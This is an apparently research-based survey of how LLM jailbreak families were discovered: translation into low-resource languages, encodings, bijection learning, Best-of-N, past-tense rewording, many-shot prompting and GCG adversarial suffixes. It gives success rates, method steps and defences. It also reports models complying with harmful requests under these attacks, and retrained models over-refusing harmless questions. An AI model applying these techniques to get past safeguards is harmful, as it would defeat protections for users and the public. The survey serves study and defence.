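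For their main experiment, Deng and colleagues added 300 requests from the human attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected. Native speakers translated all 315 requests into high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). ChatGPT's share of unsafe replies was 0.6% in English, 4.3% in the high-resource languages, 11.3% in the medium-resource ones and 14.9% in the low-resource ones. GPT-4's shares, in the same order, were 1.0%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. GPT-4 judged the replies, and its verdicts had agreed closely with human ones in the first experiment.

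The attack did not need human translators. ChatGPT's average over the nine languages was 11.2% when the researchers used Google Translate, compared with 10.2% for the human translations.

The two studies tested the same version of GPT-4, but Deng and colleagues got unsafe replies to 23% of requests in at least one of three low-resource languages, while Yong and colleagues got unsafe replies to 79% using four. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of languages. Bengali, which one study calls low-resource and the other mid-resource, had a success rate of about 13% in both. But AIM in English worked 28% of the time in one study and 56% in the other, so differences in the requests and in how replies were judged must matter too.

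Deng and colleagues also combined AIM, kept in English, with translated requests. This raised ChatGPT's unsafe rate from 72% in English to an average of 81% in the other languages. Translating AIM as well lowered the average to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT no longer fully understood the instructions. Fan, by contrast, had made the instructions work on Bing Chat by translating them, but the English version had already stopped working there. Translating a jailbreak may help only when it gets around a block on the English text.

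People guessed that refusals would weaken outside English, chose the languages and noticed the pattern across them. Google Translate can produce every prompt in these attacks, but it only translates and does not search for attacks. Some speakers of these languages had probably already bypassed a refusal without knowing it. Deng and colleagues treat such accidental bypasses as a separate risk, since someone can ask a question in Bengali simply because they speak it.

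### Are encodings and translations one family?

Yong and colleagues tested 520 requests on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The Base64 attack worked on one of them, while translating them into Zulu worked on 276. A few months earlier, Wei and colleagues had found that Base64 worked on about a third of their requests against GPT-4. The two studies used different requests, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added a defence against Base64.

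If so, a defence that stopped Base64 requests did little to stop requests translated into Zulu. That is a reason to treat encodings and natural languages as separate families, even though the same general weakness explains both. The evidence isn't conclusive because OpenAI could have simply filtered Base64 text without changing how the model responds to disguised requests. People found these jailbreaks, whether they count as one family or two.

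### Bijection learning

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests in Base64 and Morse code, and perhaps in every well-known cipher. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) describes an attack that gets around this training by using newly invented codes. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, such as a table that gives each letter its own symbol.

1. A program generates a random mapping.
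2. It writes a prompt that teaches the model this code, with examples.
3. It sends the harmful request in the code.
4. It decodes the reply. If the attempt failed, it can generate another mapping and try again.

There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to rearrange the alphabet alone, so a developer can't train against every possible code one at a time. Earlier encoding attacks relied on a particular code the model had learned in pre-training, but in this attack the model learns the code from the prompt. The attacker can make the code easier or harder, for example by changing how many letters it replaces.

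*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* reports a success rate of 86.3% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It also reports that more capable models are more vulnerable, apparently because they can learn harder codes. The attack's success depends on matching the difficulty of the code to the model, because a weak model would fail to understand a very hard code before the code had any effect on its refusals.

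Wei and colleagues had expected something similar in 2023. They argued that safety training would have more to cover as models learned to follow more kinds of input. Their example was that GPT-5 might follow ROT13 where GPT-4 could not. The later paper adds some evidence about the cause, namely that the codes make it harder for a model's safeguards to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The researchers had the idea of teaching a model an unfamiliar code before the program generated anything. This is arguably a new family, because blocking every known encoding would not stop it. The program searches over letter mappings and their complexity, so it will never return a translation into Zulu or a word drawn as a picture. It did help show which level of difficulty works best on which model, though people set up that comparison and interpreted it.

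### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, use even simpler changes. Their program randomly scrambles some letters in a harmful request, changes the case of some and replaces others, then sends the result to the target model. It repeats this with new random changes until a judge scores a reply as harmful or the program reaches its limit of N tries. For models that accept images or speech, it varies features such as the font and colour of the text, or the speed and pitch of the recording.

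With up to 10,000 tries per request, this worked on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even a kind of change that rarely works is likely to succeed eventually with that many tries, because the randomness makes the tries differ.

With so many tries, the judge is also more likely to score at least one useless attack as a success. Hughes and colleagues give examples of these errors and describe a procedure for reducing them.

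Unlike GPTFuzzer, the program draws each new variant independently of the last. It is a very basic form of automated search, since it keeps what works but uses no score to decide what to try next.

Its designers also chose every kind of change it can make. Shen and colleagues had already used one of these, random typos, in 2023 to revive jailbreaks that OpenAI appeared to have blocked. Hughes and colleagues studied the audio changes individually and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single set of changes that would work on many requests. Even a successful search could only have returned a combination of changes already on their list.

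The sampling did find which random variants happened to work, and no person could have picked those out beforehand. A developer who tests a model with a few dozen misspellings may never see a failure that appears once in several thousand. Hughes and colleagues also chose other attacks to combine with the random changes, including prefixes written by an attacker model, and the program again supplied the variants.

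### Defences since 2023

Deng and colleagues tested whether a small amount of extra training could close the language gap. They had a language model write 50 English examples, about a third of them harmful requests with safe replies and the rest ordinary questions. The model then translated them into the nine other languages, and the researchers trained ChatGPT on all 500. The average unsafe rate fell from 10.2% to 4.0% for translated requests and from 81% to 60% for translated requests combined with AIM. A larger share of safety examples made ChatGPT safer but worse at ordinary tasks. The researchers tested it only in languages included in the training, so the results don't show whether the protection would extend to Zulu.

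Developers of defences still prepare for these attacks in 2026. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a guardrail, a separate model that checks requests for AI agents. Its list of risks includes Base64, the codes used in web addresses, Chinese written in Latin letters, spaced-out words, random extra characters and sentences that mix languages. The list shows that developers take these attacks seriously, but not how often they succeed. Success rates from 2023 and 2024 can't establish the current rate either, because newer models read more languages and codes but have also had more safety training.

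The guardrail's examples also show why blocking all unusual text would be a poor solution. Each harmful example has a harmless counterpart, such as a greeting in Base64 or a question about how web addresses represent a space. A filter that rejected every encoded message would stop the attack but also hinder programmers, who routinely work with encoded text.

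## Who found the past-tense and many-shot jailbreaks?

Researchers thought of both jailbreaks and then used language models to write the prompts in bulk. In the past-tense jailbreak, the attacker asks how people did something forbidden instead of how to do it. In the many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. Both became public in 2024, although shorter versions of the many-shot attack go back to 2023.

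### The past-tense experiment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when the tense changes. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each request as a question about the past, guided by a few examples the researchers had written. They made 20 attempts per request and counted the request as a success if at least one reply was harmful. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

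| Target model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

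GPT-4 was the judge for these figures. Llama-3 70B, a stricter judge, gave lower success rates for past-tense requests, such as 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but direct requests almost never worked on either model under either judge.

Repeated tries explain only part of the effect, because a single past-tense question worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The attack nearly always worked on most models for hacking, fraud and economic harm. It did worse on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain words that make them easy to detect. It also worked less well on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. A question about the past can get general knowledge from a model, but it is an awkward way to ask for a new piece of writing.

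The future tense worked less well on every model, though usually much better than asking directly. So some of the past tense's success may come from rewording of any kind, and the rest seems to depend on the past tense itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may include more harmful requests about the future or about hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent, but they tested neither explanation. The paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, so readers can't check the future-tense wording. This is probably a copying error, since the two tenses' results differ so much.

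R2D2's developers had trained it against GCG, an automated method for finding adversarial suffixes, but this did not protect it against simply rewording requests in the past tense. It was the most vulnerable model in the table, although it also answered 23% of the direct requests.

The past-tense attack worked on OpenAI's o1 models even though they reason at length before they answer. The models' answers were often too general to help an attacker much, so the success rates probably overstate the harm. The filters OpenAI had put in front of these models blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

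### Training a model to refuse the past tense

The past-tense jailbreak is a case of mismatched generalization, like the encodings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training could prevent it. They took half of the 100 requests, paired 394 past-tense versions of them with refusals, and mixed these with ordinary conversations. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and tested it on the other half of the requests.

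When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero. But the model also refused more harmless questions on similar topics. It refused 3% of them before the extra training, 6% after training with 2% refusals, 22% with 5%, and 61% with 30%.

The protection extended to requests that were not in the training data, so the model had learned something about past-tense requests in general. Because a specific kind of training removes the weakness, there is good reason to treat the past tense as a separate jailbreak family. The case would be stronger if the researchers had also tried the future tense on the retrained model. If the training had stopped both, "requests in another tense" would be the more natural family.

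### Where did the past-tense idea come from?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion don't explain how they thought of the past-tense jailbreak. They call the result a "curious generalization gap" and write that they were not trying to build the strongest possible attack. They name Crescendo, a gradual attack over several turns published in April 2024, three months before their paper, as a close precedent. One of Crescendo's published examples ends by asking how people made a weapon in the past, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this last step is often enough by itself.

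Andriushchenko and Flammarion may have noticed the past-tense trick in Crescendo and isolated it, or thought of it separately and found the precedent later. A person probably wrote Crescendo's past-tense question too, since that attack was manual at first. On the public record, the past tense first appeared as one part of a manual attack, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion were the first to show how well it worked alone.

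Many automated searches could not have found the past-tense jailbreak because they left the request itself unchanged. Searches for adversarial suffixes add tokens after the request, and GPTFuzzer altered only the template around it. Systems in which an attacker model rewords the whole request could have changed the tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two such systems, from 2022 and 2023, as precedents for their own method.

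The paper doesn't discuss why none of them had isolated the trick, so any explanation is a guess. Lack of ability is an unlikely reason, since GPT-3.5 Turbo could do the rewording and one attempt was often enough. Perhaps attacker models did produce past-tense prompts that worked, and nobody noticed what they had in common. To discover that tense matters, somebody has to compare prompts that differ in tense and little else, and a program can maximize a success score without doing that. Attacker models may also have rarely tried the past tense because a plain historical question doesn't look like an attack. Researchers could test both guesses by counting the past-tense prompts saved from older searches and checking whether they succeeded more often than the rest.

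### Jailbreaking by example

The many-shot attack relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. If a prompt lists several reviews, each labelled positive or negative, the model will usually label the next one too. Researchers call each example a shot.

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, May 2023) contains the first known mention of a jailbreak of this kind, listing "few-shot hacking" among its types of attack. The example in its appendix seems to involve labelling the sentiment of a text, which a model would not normally refuse to do, so it isn't evidence that the technique gets past refusals.

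Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) published that evidence in October, in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Its first author is Zeming Wei of Peking University, not the Alexander Wei who led *Jailbroken*. Models can learn tasks from a few examples, so the researchers wondered whether a few harmful examples could teach a model to misbehave. Their method, the In-Context Attack, puts harmful requests with compliant answers before the real request. The examples needn't be about the same subject as that request.

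With one example, the attack on GPT-4 failed for every request from the AdvBench benchmark. It succeeded 1% of the time with five examples, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty. The paper's current version cites work from April 2024, so the GPT-4 results may have been added after the first version. The smaller open models in the study could fit only 10 or 15 examples.

People devised the attack, and the researchers then used automated search to prepare these examples. They ran GCG on Vicuna, which is easier to attack, and used Vicuna's answers as demonstrations for the other models.

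### From twenty examples to hundreds

At the start of 2023, a typical model could accept about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By early 2024, some could accept a million or more. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could do with the extra space. Researchers at Anthropic led the project, and the paper's note on contributions credits Cem Anil with developing the idea, which is a clearer record of origin than most jailbreaks have.

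The researchers used a model without safety training to write thousands of harmful questions and compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs, laid them out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the target question and sent everything as one message. Anil and colleagues point out that people could have written all the dialogues by hand, so the model mainly saved labour. The method involved no search, because the prompts did not change in response to the target's replies.

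The many-shot attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five examples in the prompt but consistently produced harmful answers with 256. Other team members repeated the test with separate code on 200 requests from HarmBench, and the attack worked on 31% of them with 128 examples. Of the other attacks HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0, the most successful was an automated method called PAIR, which worked on 2%.

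An attacker's examples do not have to match the kind of answer they want. Examples from several other kinds of harm could get Claude 2.0 to answer questions about deception, but examples about discrimination alone could not. The model therefore seems to need varied examples before it extends the pattern to a new subject.

Rao and colleagues named the few-example attack in May 2023, and Zeming Wei and colleagues measured it on harmful requests that October. Anil and colleagues, who credit both earlier papers, extended it to hundreds of examples in April 2024. The few-example and many-shot attacks exploit the same weakness, so they belong to one family that dates from 2023. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post that accompanied Anil and colleagues' paper, Anthropic says it made the attack public partly because others were likely to discover it independently.

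### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a simple curve:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n examples, and E is the average over many questions. The left-hand side is zero when the reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely, so the attacker wants it small. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls as examples are added, and K is a floor it can't go below, however many examples there are. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

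If K is zero and α is ½, quadrupling the number of examples halves the left-hand side. A reply with a probability of 50% after 8 examples would then have a probability of about 71% after 32, 84% after 128 and 88% after 256. In one of the paper's experiments, the share of insulting replies from Claude 2.0 passed 50% at around 8 examples and 90% at 256. That is close to the calculation, but the match is only suggestive, because the experiment measured the share of replies that contain any insult, while the calculation gives the probability of one particular reply.

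The value of ½ comes from a simplified model in the paper, in which a single component of the network averages the information from all n examples. If every example carries the same information, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which gives α = 1. If the examples differ, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, like that of any average of varied measurements, which gives α = ½. Anil and colleagues did not check whether real models work this way.

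They also found power laws on six harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to bad behaviour, though similar curves can have different causes. It would also explain why larger versions of Claude 2.0 tended to need fewer examples, since larger models are often better at learning from a prompt. If this explanation is right, a developer may struggle to remove the weakness without also making the model worse at learning from harmless examples.

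Zeming Wei and colleagues had offered a different theory. They treated a model as a mixture of a harmful model and a safe one, in which safety training makes the harmful share small. Each harmful example multiplies the odds of the harmful part by at least a fixed factor, so the attacker needs only a few more examples each time the developer makes the harmful share ten times smaller. Under these assumptions, the chance of a safe reply should shrink exponentially as the attacker adds examples. A power law declines more slowly, so the theory probably describes long prompts poorly.

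### Later automated refinements

Within months, researchers began using automated search to improve the attack. To make it work in short prompts, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, collected a pool of example dialogues and used random search to find a combination that worked well. They also inserted special markers like those chat models use to separate speakers' turns. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and mostly more than 95%, against Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, even with defences designed to catch adversarial suffixes.

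*PANDAS* (2025) also chooses its examples adaptively, and adds affirmations and negative demonstrations to the invented dialogues. Both methods make better use of examples in a prompt, but they build on an attack that people had already published. The program in the 2024 study could find a better selection of dialogues from its pool, but no such selection would be a new jailbreak family.

### Defences against many-shot attacks

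Anil and colleagues used the power law to judge defences. They found that ordinary safety training raises C but leaves α almost unchanged, so the attack becomes harder at first but each added example still helps. Training models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples had the same result.

If K is zero and α is ½, a defence that doubles C forces the attacker to use four times as many examples. This would be useful protection for a model that accepts only short prompts, but much less useful when the maximum prompt length has grown more than a hundredfold in about a year. A developer could limit prompt length, but users would lose the benefit of longer prompts.

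Changing the prompt before the model reads it worked better. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against an undefended Claude 2.0. Zeming Wei and colleagues had proposed adding examples of refusals, which lowered the rate only to 54%. Adding a written warning before and after the user's text lowered it to 2%. The researchers did not settle how much the warning would interfere with ordinary use. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that it had put some mitigations in place and was working on others.

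The many-shot attack still worked when Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", and it even seemed to become more effective. This makes the attack harder for a filter to recognise by its layout.

Later work indicates that the problem extends beyond Anthropic's models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (May 2025) still listed safety at every prompt length as a direction for future research.

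Developers have had about two years to respond to both attacks, so these success rates are probably out of date. The past-tense attack was probably easier to fix, since a few hundred training examples were enough to stop it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Testing a many-shot attack with only a few dozen examples could make a model look safer than it is, so a developer would need to test a current model at the full prompt length it accepts and check whether α has fallen or only C has risen.

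## How did automated search find adversarial suffixes, and what did people supply?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in July 2023, seems to have been the first method to find adversarial suffixes that reliably jailbreak safety-trained chatbots. Nobody appears to have written one of these mostly unreadable strings by hand, so they are the strongest example of a jailbreak family found by automated search. But people chose the search's target, which they took from a jailbreak already in use.

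### Earlier searches over text

GCG grew out of attempts to fool programs that sort text into categories. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked for small changes that would make such a program misclassify a news story. In one example, the program correctly classified a report about a South African township as world news. Changing a single letter made it classify the report as science and technology with 95% confidence.

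Testing every letter at every position would have been slow, so Ebrahimi and colleagues used the network's gradient, which measures how quickly its error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network let them estimate the effect of every possible letter swap. The method requires white-box access.

They also wanted the changed text to mean the same thing to a human reader. That was easy when they swapped single letters, but when they swapped whole words, this requirement limited them to 41 successful examples, about 2% of the film reviews they could have used.

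Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short "trigger" that would work when added to any input, leaving the original text unchanged. One of their target models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made the model label 99.43% of the valid inferences as contradictions, because that word was the strongest sign of a contradiction in the training data.

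They also found six tokens that led GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to make explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The tokens made no sense as text, and they worked almost as well on a version of GPT-2 three times the size. This wasn't a jailbreak, because GPT-2 had no safety training to get around.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used a similar search for the harmless purpose of finding prompts that reveal what a model knows. Their program used the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then measured the exact effect of each one and kept the best. On film reviews, a model was 91% accurate with the program's prompt and 85% accurate with one the researchers had written. The program's prompt was a run of unrelated words, and Shin and colleagues remark that human intuition would struggle to produce it.

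*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones and colleagues, 2023) presented ARCA, which also evaluates a shortlist of candidates exactly but searches for a prompt and an output at the same time. Researchers therefore had most of the parts of GCG by early 2023. Others had tried such searches on safety-trained chatbots and failed to get reliable results before *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG.

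Images had been easier to attack than text, because a program can use the gradient to adjust each pixel slightly but can only swap a token for a different one. In 2023 several groups optimized images to attack models that accept pictures. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) write in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* that early attacks on modern language models succeeded only where the attacker had an extra input of this kind. One of the image papers appeared in June 2023, a month before GCG, so optimized images may slightly predate suffixes as a jailbreak family found by automated search.

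### What GCG tries to minimize

GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds 20 tokens after it. To improve those tokens, it needs a score that can rise even while the model is still refusing. Zou and colleagues chose the probability that the reply opens by agreeing and repeating the request, starting with words like "Sure, here is".

If the wanted opening consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the loss is

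L(suffix) = −Σ log p(t_i | prompt, suffix, t_<i)

where t_<i stands for the tokens of the opening that come before t_i. Each term is large when the model finds the next wanted token unlikely. The loss is zero if the opening is certain, so the search tries to make it as small as possible.

Zou and colleagues relied on the model to follow an affirmative opening with the harmful content, which their formula does not cover. Prefix injection works on the same principle, but a person asks the model for the opening directly.

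Repeating the request in the opening of the target response also matters, because a search that aimed only for the word "Sure" could succeed with a suffix that made the model forget the request and tell a joke.

### One step of the search

GCG repeats the same four operations, in the main experiments 500 times.

1. It computes the gradient of the loss for the current suffix. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this gives a rough estimate for each of 640,000 possible swaps.
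2. At each position it keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these at random and computes the exact loss for each.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss.

An invented example shows why both the estimate and the exact test are useful. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, and the suffix is A A A. The attacker wants the model's reply to open with two particular tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 2%, and the second a probability of 50% if the first is already there. The whole opening therefore has a probability of 1%, and the loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.61. The program shortlists two tokens at each position, which makes six possible swaps, and tests four of them.

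| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Probability of the opening after the swap | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 to E | −1.6 | 1.8% | 4.02 |
| Position 2 to C | −2.1 | 0.4% | 5.52 |
| Position 3 to D | −1.9 | 2.5% | 3.69 |
| Position 3 to B | −1.2 | 8.0% | 2.53 |

According to the gradient, putting C in position 2 should help, but that swap makes the opening less likely. The estimate is only reliable for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The program catches the mistake with the exact test and puts B in position 3 instead. The suffix is now A A B, and the opening's probability has risen from 1% to 8%. The program then computes a new gradient, because the new token in position 3 may change which tokens would help elsewhere.

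HotFlip follows the best estimate, so it would have chosen C. AutoPrompt would have run the exact test, but it picks one position in advance at each step, so if it had picked position 1, it would have missed the improvement at position 3. Zou and colleagues say this difference between AutoPrompt and GCG seems minor but has a large effect.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, GCG adds up their losses. It starts with one request and includes another only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. It can also add up the losses from several models, which makes the suffix more likely to work on a model it wasn't tested on.

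### Why people didn't find these strings by hand

There are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁰. A full run of GCG tests 256,000 of them, using the gradient to choose each one. A person typing one string every second without rest could test as many in about three days, but would almost certainly find nothing without the gradient.

The size of the search space can't fully explain why people didn't find these suffixes by hand. Many different suffixes work, and repeated runs of GCG return different ones. People also find jailbreaks in an equally large space of ordinary sentences, because they can guess what a sentence will do.

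Lack of feedback is probably the greater obstacle. A refusal usually looks much the same whether the model had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of agreeing, so someone reading the replies can't tell that a suffix is improving. In the example above, a person who tried A A B would still fail to get the wanted opening 92% of the time and would have little reason to keep the B. GCG can measure the improvement directly from the model's probabilities.

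Zou and colleagues also wondered why researchers hadn't built such an attack earlier, given how little they had to add to existing methods. They suggest it was partly because of habits from work on text classifiers. Researchers there were used to keeping a text's meaning intact, because unreadable text has no correct category and so reveals very little about a classifier. An attack on a chatbot can add unreadable text after a harmful request, because the chatbot has still failed if it answers the request.

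### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and on the more resistant Llama-2-7B-Chat. They ran AutoPrompt with the same objective and the same number of tests per step, so the comparison measures the difference between the two search algorithms.

| Task | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact harmful sentence | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
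| Answer a request, with a suffix made for it | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| Answer 100 new requests, with one suffix for all | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

Two other search algorithms never did better than 11% on any of these tasks.

AutoPrompt, a 2020 algorithm designed to find out what models know, could jailbreak Vicuna almost as often as GCG once people gave it the right objective. GCG's improvements mattered much more against Llama 2 and for making models output exact sentences. The 2023 breakthrough therefore came partly from a better search algorithm and partly from people choosing a better objective.

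It is unclear how strictly Zou and colleagues judged these successes. They say that a reply had to make a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, and that assessing this could require human judgement. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) says it follows their scoring, but describes it as counting any reply as a success if it contains none of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", which would include nonsensical replies.

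An automated search can meet its objective without producing anything useful to an attacker. When Geiping and colleagues made the search minimize the probability of a list of refusal phrases, Llama 2 still refused, but in imitation Shakespearean English.

### Transfer to closed models

An attacker can't run GCG on a model whose weights are secret, but a suffix found on one model often works on another. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on five commercial models with 388 new requests.

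| Target model | Request alone | Told to start with "Sure, here's" | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 87.9% and 53.6%. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of the available suffixes worked. For PaLM 2, the researchers also allowed eight replies to each prompt.

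The manual attack in the third column uses a plain instruction to get the same opening that the suffixes are meant to produce. It never worked on Claude 1, while a single suffix worked on more than a third of the requests. The suffix must therefore have some effect that the plain instruction does not.

GPT-3.5 may have been unusually vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. Attacks on image classifiers are known to transfer better between models when one has learned from the other's outputs. Zou and colleagues raise this possibility and propose testing it with open models trained on the replies of other chatbots. They also found that transfer got worse if the search ran too long, because the suffix became too specialized for the models it had been optimized on.

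People could raise the success rates further by combining the search with manual prompting. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, often with a change as small as asking for a "tutorial" instead of "instructions", and nearly all of them then succeeded. To get a harmful answer from Claude 2, the researchers first played a word game with the model in which other words stood for the sensitive ones.

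### What people supplied

People supplied the idea that adversarial suffixes might exist. Researchers had known for about a decade that small, optimized changes to a picture could make an image classifier fail, and Zou and colleagues set out to do the equivalent for chatbots. They also chose the affirmative opening, which they credit to earlier work on manual jailbreaks and on images. They write that all three main elements of GCG had appeared elsewhere in very similar forms, and that combining them carefully made the attack reliable.

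People also chose the search space, which was the tokens placed after a fixed request. They supplied a set of harmful requests, each with the opening they guessed a successful reply would have. GCG started from a row of exclamation marks, whereas GPTFuzzer needed human-written templates. With no guidance about which tokens might work, GCG found suffixes that people could not have guessed.

### What is in the strings?

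Zou and colleagues noticed fragments of English in some suffixes, though many others had no obvious meaning. One contained a garbled instruction to repeat the first sentence and include the word "Sure". GCG had produced a rough version of prefix injection from an arbitrary starting string. This is weak evidence of independent rediscovery, because the loss already rewarded responses that began this way.

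Geiping and colleagues made a more systematic study. They ran GCG, mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with many goals besides jailbreaking, such as making the model swear, reveal its hidden instructions, promise a refund or end the conversation. They then looked for patterns in the resulting strings.

Fragments of computer code were the most common. They seem to lead the model to treat its reply as program output, where the usual rules about polite conversation don't apply. Some strings contained words from other languages. Others imitated the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, or opened brackets without closing them. The model often closed the brackets in its reply, as though it were still completing the user's text. Geiping and colleagues call this "role hacking" and say they had not seen it before, though others may have.

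Geiping and colleagues conclude that the search rediscovered strategies that people had worked hard to find. Some of the resemblances may be superficial. The optimized strings didn't translate the request, and they mostly contained words from languages with plenty of training text, such as German, Russian and Chinese, so they may not exploit the same weakness as the low-resource-language jailbreaks. Geiping and colleagues also found many names of invented people in the refund attacks and interpreted them as appeals to authority, which is plausible but hard to check.

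These cases are still worth taking seriously because a search like GCG, unlike an attacker model, has no training data of its own. If it arrives at a known trick without a hint from its objective, it must have found the trick through the target model's behaviour.

The blog post *Subspace Rerouting* describes a related search on small models. A few of the resulting strings named a well-known fictional character, and the model answered in keeping with the character. This looks like role play, though the author had not given the search any role-play prompts. But such readable strings were exceptions among hundreds of results, and a person picked them out afterwards.

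These patterns don't seem to be essential to an attack, and Geiping and colleagues see no evidence that they are. For the task of revealing hidden instructions, they restricted the search to particular kinds of token. An example string with no letters worked 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for strings from the usual set of tokens. Removing code-related tokens made the attack less effective but didn't stop it. The patterns are what the search tends to find when its tokens aren't restricted.

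### Glitch tokens

Some of the tokens that kept appearing in the Llama 2 strings were glitch tokens, which the model has hardly ever seen in training and which may make it behave strangely. Developers build a model's vocabulary from a sample of text before they train the model. If that sample contains many repetitive web pages that are rare in the training data, the vocabulary can include glitch tokens.

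Rumbelow and Watkins had already described glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in early 2023, but Geiping and colleagues believe they were the first to report any in Llama's vocabulary. They noticed these tokens only because the search used them so often.

In this small but fairly clear case, a search found a flaw that nobody had directed it towards. The general weakness already had a name, though, and researchers still had to recognise the tokens as examples of it. A developer can remove the flaw by checking the vocabulary before training, but that would not stop suffixes made of ordinary tokens.

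### Suffixes that take over the reply

Researchers have also studied what a suffix does inside the model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Unleashing the Unseen* that a suffix carries a feature, such as a style or format for the reply, which can be strong enough to dominate everything else in the prompt.

Before a model picks the first token of its reply, it turns the whole prompt into a long list of numbers. Zhao and colleagues compared the list for a request plus a suffix with the lists for each alone. When the suffix was 20 exclamation marks, the combined list had a correlation of 0.99 with the request and 0.01 with the suffix. With suffixes from GCG, the correlation was 0.57 with the request and 0.73 with the suffix, so the suffix had become the stronger influence.

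They then made suffixes using only harmless material. They had a model rewrite the answers to ordinary questions in one format, either as poems or as point-by-point lists, and searched for a suffix that would produce this format on any question. Each suffix did so about 87% of the time on Llama 2. When the researchers added them to 520 harmful requests, the list suffix produced harmful answers to 67.8% of them, and the poem suffix produced none.

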